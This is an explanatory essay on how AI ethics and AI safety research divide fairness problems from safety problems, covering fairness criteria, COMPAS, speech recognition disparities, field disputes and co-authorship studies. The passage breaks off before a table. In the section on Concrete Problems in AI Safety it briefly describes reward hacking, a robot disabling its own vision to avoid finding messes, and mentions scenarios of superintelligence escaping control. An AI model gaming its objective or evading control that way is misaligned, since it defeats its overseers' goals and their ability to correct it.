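# How AI research separates fairness problems from safety problems

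## What makes a failure a fairness problem or a safety problem?

Researchers who study the harm done by AI usually sort failures into fairness problems and safety problems. A fairness problem is a failure they judge by comparing how a system treats or serves different people or groups. A standard example is a hiring tool that marks down women. A safety problem is a failure they judge by the harm it causes or could cause, such as a factory robot crushing a hand, which is also a standard example. They disagree about how severe that harm must be and what kinds count. Some failures meet both definitions.

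Suppose the software that detects pedestrians through a car's camera misses 1% of adults and 3% of children. A fairness researcher would point out that it misses children three times as often as adults, while a safety engineer looking at the same misses would point out that the car may not brake for somebody standing in the road.

Researchers usually look for unfairness in a model by reporting results separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Suppose a system misses 3% of child pedestrians, but most pedestrians in the test are adults and the overall miss rate is close to 1%. If the testers reported only the average, readers would not know about the 3%.

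### Counting errors by group

A performance gap is the difference between groups in how often a system errs. For the detector, it is two percentage points. A system can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that isn't (a false positive), as when the car brakes for a shadow. The detector's false alarms don't involve a real pedestrian, so nobody can sort them into adults and children, and the comparison uses only misses. Most work on fairness criteria developed around decisions about people, such as bail, loans and diagnoses, where both types of error affect the person being assessed.

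Two criteria dominate that work. G is a person's group, a or b. Y is 1 if the person really has a condition, such as a disease, and 0 if not. Ŷ is the system's yes-or-no answer, and S is its score between 0 and 1.

Equal error rates requires two things:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The system misses the same share of ill people in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people in both.

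Calibration requires that, for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

In words, of all the people who score 0.7, 70% turn out to have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

Two standards that both sound fair came into open conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute. The newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same thing in both groups.

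The reason is arithmetic. For example, a screening test might be used on two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the condition. The base rate is 50% in the first group and 30% in the second. In each group, the test catches 80% of the people who are ill, and 80% of the people it flags are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 300 |
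| Ill people the test flags | 400 | 240 |
| Healthy people the test flags | 100 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill people the test misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy people the test flags | 20% | 8.6% |

A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B, though nobody deliberately biased the test. Group A has more ill people, so the test flags more people there. One flag in five is wrong in both groups, so group A has more false alarms among fewer healthy people (500 against 700).

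Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this into one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Equal PPV is the counterpart of calibration for a system that gives only yes-or-no answers. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. Forcing one rate to match makes the other worse. To lower group A's false positive rate to 8.6% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the test would have to miss 329 of the group's 500 ill people instead of 100.

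In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive value and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores. Calibrated scores can have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the condition and among those who do not, only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. This holds whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores. Researchers on educational and employment tests had already encountered versions of this conflict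 in the 1960s and 1970s.

The theorem's practical importance is less clear than the theorem itself. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing small disparities left many models that came close to meeting every criterion. This is compatible with the proof, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the criteria can nearly hold together only in cases close to one of the two exceptions, and many real groups have fairly similar base rates. Where base rates differ a lot, someone has to choose which criteria to prioritize.

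The sensible choice of fairness criterion depends on how errors affect people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false-alarm rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Each suggestion depends on a judgement about which mistake does more harm, so choosing a fairness criterion involves assessing harm.

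A performance gap between groups is also weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups when the groups' data differ. A child fills less of the camera's image than an adult at the same distance, so part of the detector's gap might remain even with excellent engineering. The gap might also exist because the developers collected too few pictures of children.

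The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a smile detector misses more women's smiles, and an engineer reduces the problem by adding images of women. In the second, a colleague tries the same fix on a tool that rates job candidates, but it doesn't help because the human ratings the tool learned from were a poor measure of ability. Someone deciding whether the pedestrian detector is unfair will want to know whether its errors come from missing data or poor labels, but a child in the road is in the same danger in both cases.

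### What safety engineers measure

Safety engineering distinguishes between harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a working system, it helps to think of a hazard as a state that can lead to harm under some conditions. One example is a car moving towards a pedestrian whom its software has not detected. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

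By these definitions, the detector's 1% and 3% miss rates are not yet risks. The probability part of risk depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. A 3% miss rate is a much smaller risk in a car moving slowly through a depot with an alert driver than in one travelling at 50 km/h outside a school. To calculate a risk from an error rate, an engineer needs facts about roads, speeds, brakes and drivers that no fairness criterion requires.

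The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe and still carry some risk. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Standard-setters can also weigh cost and what is technically achievable. The procedure is to identify the likely users, uses and hazards, estimate the risk to the affected user group, reduce it if it is not tolerable, and then check again.

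Groups do appear in that loop. ISO/IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, or physical or mental condition, and they ask for special consideration of children. An engineer who followed the guide would therefore have good reason to look at children separately, but would compare their risk with a tolerable level or with the record of similar products. The loop doesn't require children's risk to equal adults' risk.

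A fairness researcher asks how one group fares compared with another, while a safety engineer asks how much harm occurs, so they can judge the same system differently. Suppose a detector misses 1% of adults and 3% of children. Making it worse until it also misses 3% of adults would close the gap without making anyone safer, which philosophers call levelling down. Improving it until it misses one in 100,000 adults and three in 100,000 children would preserve the threefold ratio, although the remaining risk may well be tolerable.

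Fairness and safety problems can overlap. Tolerable risk depends on social values, so a society may decide to tolerate less risk to children than to adults, and its safety standard then includes a comparison between groups. Some fairness researchers judge a model by its worst-group error, the error rate of the group it serves worst. This is still a fairness measure, but it reflects how badly the model serves that group and not only the gap between groups. Choosing the right target for the detector requires figures beyond the two percentages.

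### Which kinds of unfairness can injure someone

Most fairness problems do not cause injury in the engineer's sense of the word. *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, introduced the standard way to classify them. Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and harms of representation occur when it demeans or stereotypes a group or fails to recognise that the group exists. Later work added quality-of-service harms, in which a system works worse for some people.

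The pedestrian detector belongs in the last category, where the harms described in much of the literature are mild. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists alienation, extra effort and loss of a service or its benefits, which fits a voice assistant that fails to recognize speech in some accents. The list does not include bodily injury, but injury becomes possible when the service is protection. When a pedestrian detector works badly for a child, the benefit the child loses is protection from being hit by a car.

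An allocation failure can injure people when the resource is medical care. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, includes wrongly denied kidney transplants among its examples of lost opportunity, alongside welfare benefits and mortgages. Wrongly denying any of the three is an allocation failure, but only the transplant denial would obviously belong on an engineer's list of hazards, since a refused mortgage doesn't directly damage health or property.

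Representational harms are the hardest to classify as fairness or safety problems. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm as the strengthening of damaging social hierarchies, which happens as soon as a system produces the text. Effects on readers' beliefs and states of mind may come then or later. An insult can damage someone's mental health, and a stereotype can lead another person to act violently, but these injuries depend on how people react, and an engineer would struggle to estimate their probability. Someone who counts only measurable injury as a safety problem will therefore exclude most representational harms.

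### Three communities and the line between them

The detector falls within the scope of three research communities. AI ethics focuses on discrimination, accountability and social harm, and its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). AI safety focuses on accidents, misuse, catastrophic risk and misaligned systems, which pursue goals their designers did not intend. Its members disagree about how to define the field. Safety engineering, which is much older than either, finds, estimates and reduces hazards in aircraft, vehicles, medical devices and other systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) counts it among the roots of both AI fields, which began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s.

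The research communities worry about different harms. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) associates AI safety with extinction, fair machine learning with inequity, and research on robots and other automated systems that work around people with accidents. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds that AI ethics focuses on injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks from new AI capabilities. A pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults is likely to cause an accident, treats people unequally, and could kill someone without any further advance in AI. It is therefore near the center of safety engineering's concerns, clearly a concern of AI ethics, and a marginal one for AI safety as these two studies describe it.

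Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for how researchers decide what belongs to their field. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noticed that philosophers had failed to find a feature that separates science from everything else, while scientists drew the line every day without trouble. Gieryn called it boundary-work when scientists credit science with selected characteristics to mark off other activities as non-science.

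The characteristics that scientists claimed for science changed with the rival they faced. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the authority of the Church. He presented it as abstract and pure when he argued against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs were already plainly useful. Anatomists in Edinburgh protected their standing as the experts on the brain by keeping phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull, out of lecture halls and learned societies. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from its applications when it argued against government secrecy rules, then stressed how much technology owed to basic research when it argued for funding.

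Gieryn drew three purposes of boundary-work from these cases: expanding into territory that others claim, keeping rivals out, and protecting a profession's autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. All the cases concern the boundary between science and non-science. Gieryn suggested that specialties within science do the same to one another but did not study any, so applying the idea to AI ethics and AI safety extends it beyond his cases and needs separate evidence.

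Gieryn also did not accuse anyone of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied. Similarly, a researcher who classifies the detector as a fairness problem and one who classifies it as a safety problem can both be right, and each may gain funding or authority from the choice. The fact that a community benefits from a label does not make the label wrong.

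## How did fairness and safety become separate fields?

Researchers were studying unfair software long before the subject had its own conference. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. They wanted designers to treat freedom from bias as a mark of quality, alongside reliability and accuracy. One type they described, emergent bias, can appear when a system's users differ from the people its designers had in mind. Twenty years later, a founding paper of AI safety described much the same failure as distribution shift, a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data it receives in use. Researchers in the two fields therefore had overlapping ideas early on about what could go wrong, but they separated over which cases worried them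 most, and then over what would count as a fix.

### Decisions about people

The fairness field developed around decisions. In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop in Montreal at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. NeurIPS's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, described the workshop as a response to a White House review of big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The organisers listed commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas of concern and asked what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would look like, but did not mention accidents. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had left an industry job in 2011 to study such questions, attended and wrote about the day on the blog mathbabe. In *Fairness, accountability, and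 transparency in big data models* (2014), she was "super excited" that the workshop had happened at all.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* brought the subject to a much wider public in May 2016. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They found that false alarm rates differed by race and that COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders, labelling 47.7% of them as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black reoffenders.

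ProPublica presented both gaps as racial disparities, and the argument that followed was mostly about fairness. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to the article, said that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out why different fairness criteria conflict. Somebody worried about crime victims could also have read the misses as a safety problem, since a judge who trusts a low score may release a person who goes on to hurt someone. ProPublica also found that only 20% of the people the tool expected to commit violent crimes did so, a poor result for any group.

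The workshop grew into a conference in February 2018, when more than 450 people were due to meet at New York University's law school. The organisers of the conference, called ACM FAccT since 2020, wanted lawyers and social scientists there as well as computer scientists. One paper in the first proceedings, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), became a model for later audits. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and reported the results by skin type and gender together. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Readers could understand the finding without a theory of future AI because companies were already selling the products.

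### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

AI safety began with concerns about hypothetical machines. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system whose top goal was to make paperclips, and which turned the Earth into paperclip factories. He argued that superintelligence could turn out either very well or catastrophically, so researchers should work on aligning it before it exists. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Fairness criteria compare how well a system serves different groups, so they are little use for thinking about an outcome in which everyone dies.

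In 2015 the two fields were not yet clearly separate. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which 8,600 people had signed by the following year. The attached agenda covered law, privacy and employment as well as the control of very capable systems.

A narrower agenda followed in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on, and illustrated them with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

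- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which stray objects people want to keep, although nobody has time to answer a question about each one.
- **Safe exploration:** it may try out mopping strategies, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
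- **Distribution shift:** what it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Roytburg and Miller connect the problem of side effects to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, and scalable oversight to supervising a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues separated their work somewhat from these ideas. They placed both Bostrom and Yudkowsky's institute in a separate "Futurist Community", and wrote that extreme scenarios can make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. They thought practical work on existing systems would be useful whether the risks were near or distant.

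### Where the 2016 paper put fairness

The paper defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other implementation mistakes. This definition can cover discrimination. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool to imitate its past decisions, and the tool marks down women, which the company never wanted. The behaviour is unintended and harmful, and it comes from a badly chosen objective.

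Amodei and colleagues nevertheless treat fairness as separate from accidents. In the introduction they support work on fairness, privacy, security and economics, and then turn to "another class of problem". Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they list one question about fairness, which is how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate. They include similar entries for privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They acknowledge that many of these topics overlap with accidents, and they expect fruitful work in the areas of overlap.

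This is a mild case of what Gieryn called boundary-work. Amodei and colleagues marked off their subject from the futurists by stressing experiments and existing systems, and from fairness by declaring a different scope. They gave reasons for the first boundary and hardly any for the second. Nor did they treat fairness researchers as rivals or amateurs, as Gieryn's anatomists treated the phrenologists. It looks more like a division of labour in a paper that already had five problems to cover, though readers who took the five problems as a map of the whole field would find fairness at its edge. (Raji and Dobbe later criticised the paper for leaving out much of what goes wrong in real deployments.)

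One argument in the paper did give safety researchers a reason to focus on more autonomous systems. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as systems gained autonomy. Systems that only give a person recommendations, "such as speech systems", typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it.

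COMPAS also only outputs a recommendation. A month before the paper appeared, ProPublica had described the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high score, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, and said it would probably have been 18 months originally without COMPAS. A human made the final decision, and initially made the harm worse by trusting the score. The case shows that human review is a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes, although a single case does not refute a claim about what is typical, and prison is not an injury in the engineer's sense.

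The boundary is also less clear in the paper's text than in its headings. The chapter on distribution shift gives examples of harmful errors that include a confident wrong diagnosis, an overloaded power grid, and a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as unproblematic. An AI ethics researcher would recognise the last as a possible representational harm.

### Two tests of accented speech

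The same chapter proposes training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. Amodei and colleagues observed that existing systems transcribed such speech badly and were usually overconfident about the result. The challenge was to produce well-calibrated results on the new recordings, "if not necessarily good results", without performing worse on the original ones.

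Calibration here means that the system's confidence in its transcription matches its accuracy. If it is 65% confident in each of a thousand words, about 650 of them should be right. A system that got a third of an accented speaker's words wrong would be well calibrated if it reported about two-thirds confidence in them. This is useful because the software can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, or hand over to a person, when its confidence is low. But the accented speaker would still have to repeat more sentences than everyone else.

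Four years later, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, treated a closely related failure as a fairness problem. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The two sets of recordings each had 2,141 snippets, which the researchers had matched on length and on the speakers' age and gender. They then compared the machine transcripts with human ones and calculated the word error rate:

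WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person said. The average error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, at 0.41. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

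Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. They ruled out vocabulary, since Google's system, for example, had in its vocabulary at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used. Grammar was also an unlikely cause. The companies' language models were private, so the researchers tested three public ones, and the Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier for them to predict. Finally, the researchers compared identically worded short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said.

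| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

With the words held constant, the remaining difference had to come from how they sounded. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the companies had probably trained their systems on too little audio from Black speakers. Regional accents may explain part of the gap, because the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. But error rates rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a snippet, which suggests that dialect contributed. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the Californian figures.

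A system trained on one kind of speech and used on another is a clear case of distribution shift. The proposed remedies are also similar. Koenecke and colleagues asked for more diverse training data, and Amodei and colleagues had suggested training on several distributions, which one of them had already found helpful in speech recognition. But the tests require different things of a developer. A company could pass the 2016 test without narrowing the racial gap at all, and it could close the gap with software that was still overconfident about everyone's speech.

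The researchers also worried about different consequences. Koenecke and colleagues pointed to employers who use transcripts to assess job interviews, courts that use them as records, and people with physical impairments who depend on hands-free computing. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) studied the psychological effects and found that failures made African American users feel othered. Physical safety becomes relevant when the same technology is used in clinical work. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. One Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, which discusses the gap under health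 equity. A nurse who relied on such a transcript could miss a symptom in either group. Speech systems looked fairly harmless in 2016 because a person would read the output, but a nurse can catch a transcript's mistake only by remembering what the patient said.

### Extinction, inequity and accident

Andrus and colleagues trace the separation to the danger each field focused on, which was extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for research on robots and vehicles (which they call "human-in-the-loop autonomy"). They argue that researchers in each field built mathematical tools suited to their own danger, and then tended to see social problems in the form those tools could handle.

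The characteristic problem in AI safety is value alignment, or whether a system's objective matches what people want. One approach uses ideas from game theory to have the machine infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Fairness researchers write criteria such as equal error rates and enforce them by adjusting the data, the training or the final outputs. Autonomy researchers borrow from control theory. For a lane change, they might have a car plan around the likely behaviour of other drivers, and add a backup that takes over if someone behaves unexpectedly. The backup uses reachability analysis, which calculates the states the car could reach from its current one, so that the car can avoid the dangerous ones.

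A pedestrian detector that misses more children than adults shows how each of the three could miss part of the same failure. Reachability analysis can keep a car away from every person its software has detected, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child the software has missed. Amodei and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2016, noting that a safety check can fail silently if it relies on a learned vision system to determine that the road is clear. They did not ask whether it would fail more often for some people. A fairness criterion would reveal the gap between children and adults, but not whether the car could still stop.

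The three-part scheme is an interpretation, and Andrus and colleagues call their identification of the third field somewhat speculative. Their label for AI safety suits Bostrom better than *Concrete Problems*, whose hazards involve vases, electrical outlets and power grids. The 2016 paper studied harms closer to those that the autonomy researchers study. It belongs with AI safety more because of who took up its agenda and the larger accidents they feared would follow.

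Andrus and colleagues wanted graduate students to learn to work across these divisions. They proposed training similar to the clinics where medical students treat patients and law students represent clients. They argued that students who spend time with the people a system affects are less likely to mistake a convenient formula for the problem.

### The public quarrel

Until 2020 the two fields mostly ignored each other. That December, a dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru made AI ethics famous, but it had little to do with AI safety. Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said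 the paper ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google fired Mitchell two months later, alleging that she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was published at FAccT in 2021. Emily Bender, Gebru, Mitchell (under a pseudonym) and Angelina McMillan-Major argued that ever larger language models did serious environmental harm, absorbed dominant and sometimes abusive views from the internet, and produced fluent text that people mistook for understanding. One of their examples is hard to classify as only a fairness problem. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software, which only produced text for people to read, translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

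Critics targeted AI safety directly in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

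All four researchers replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the letter drew attention to hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and away from three things already happening: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a central moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also objected that talk of powerful minds makes software seem responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and said companies should be responsible for making their tools "safe to use".

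Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention, and that citing researchers for one sentence did not imply that they endorsed the letter. The second point is fair but doesn't address the complaint about priorities. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because in the same statement they agreed with its call for watermarking, which is meant to help people recognise synthetic media. Their charge is stronger on labour and data, since the letter contained no specific proposals about either.

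Roytburg and Miller count the broad support for a pause as common ground between the fields. That seems to overstate the agreement, since Gebru and colleagues criticized the letter calling for the pause. Both camps wanted governments to restrain the companies, but they disagreed sharply about why.

The harshest criticism concerned the origins of AI safety's ideas. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that these movements overlap in membership and ideas and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that the movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability for the harm their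 products do to marginalised people.

Defenders of AI safety have several answers. Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent among rationalists and effective altruists, had argued in 2022 that nobody needs longtermism to worry about extinction, because a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive now. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, defending transhumanism, replied in 2023 that the acronym treats movements with very different politics as a single conspiracy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to suppose that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

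Knowing who funded an idea and whom it ignored doesn't settle whether a machine that pursues the wrong objective is dangerous. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that developers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They say developers should build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers know how to write safety procedures. A safety engineer would find this familiar, since risk assessments usually start by identifying a product's users and uses. Many AI safety researchers also think companies should not be racing to build AGI. Others reply that companies will build it anyway, so somebody has to work out how to control it.

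Fairness work drew criticism too. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. This argument has some force against broad statements of principle, but much less against *Gender Shades* or the speech recognition study. Both gave companies error rates to reduce, and the speech recognition study also identified a probable cause.

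### Attempts at reconciliation

Efforts to bring the fields together began before the dispute between them was at its worst. In 2018, Seth Baum proposed reconciling the "near-term" and "long-term" factions, and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that present and future problems are connected, so research on one can help with the other.

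Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) and questioned the labels. They pointed out that people who call a problem "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced AI, has lasting effects, is uncertain, or would be extreme in scale. A problem can have one of these features without the others. Car software that fails to detect children is existing technology, but a death is permanent. A biased hiring tool also uses existing technology, but it could shape careers for decades if most large employers adopt it. Sorting either problem by date leaves out most of what someone would need to know to judge its urgency.

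In a 2021 paper, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas looked for agreement on policy using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same practical step for different reasons. For example, a fairness researcher might support an audit requirement to expose discrimination, and a safety researcher might support it to expose dangerous capabilities. Such agreement can be difficult to reach. Two years later, critics of the pause letter rejected its reasons so strongly that the proposals both sides supported got little attention.

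The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both safety and ethics, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. In a study addressed to its members, Roytburg and Miller warned that most collaborations still stay within one field. A shared conference could help, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how people can attend the same one and still talk past each other, with one panel for fairness and another for alignment.

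Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers should begin with shared problems. They leave open whether the communities or their moral outlooks can or should merge, since separate groups may notice different things. Accented speech would be a good shared problem to start with. A joint test could require a system to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, as Amodei and colleagues wanted, and could report the system's error rate for each group of speakers, as Koenecke and colleagues did.

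## How far apart are the two fields, and does one take attention from the other?

Three recent studies sorted thousands of papers to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety, and all three found a wide gap. One looked at who writes papers together, another at whether papers discuss the other field, and the third at which harms papers mention. All three leave out most of safety engineering because they collected papers on AI and its ethics. An engineer who tests pedestrian detectors, for example, may well publish at a vehicle conference instead.

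### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all the keywords found in it belonged to that field, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations in this network stay within one field.

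The 83.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown of its 4,564 authors. Of these, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed, so one would expect a large share of collaborations to involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. All three percentages are consistent if 47% of collaborations join two safety researchers, 36% join two ethics researchers and 17% cross between the fields. Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for collaborations involving mixed authors. The calculation apparently either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it dropped them, the 83.1% covers only the pure safety and pure ethics authors, who make up about half of the network.

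Of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller counted, 17% cross between the two fields. About half would if people chose co-authors without regard to field. But the labels create part of this difference. Co-authors share papers, and those papers help determine both people's labels, so two people who have only ever written together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling breaks the connection between co-authors' labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the separation comes from that connection.

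The "mixed" label, however, is probably too broad, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation". A fairness paper with either word in its abstract could count as mixed, and so could its authors. The share of researchers who work on both subjects is probably well below 51%.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher in the pairs they studied. They found that 88.1% of these chains run through the best-connected 5% of authors. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. However, when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, 86.4% of the chains between the two random groups still ran through the top 5%. Prolific authors connect the whole network, and the boundary between safety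 and ethics adds less than two percentage points to their share of the chains.

The same thing happens within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, maps the network of researchers behind 200 AI safety papers. Those with several affiliations made up less than 10% of the network but more than 60% of the quarter of researchers who did most to connect it.

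Roytburg and Miller's figures on distance are also less dramatic than their summary. They calculated what share of author pairs a chain of a given length can connect:

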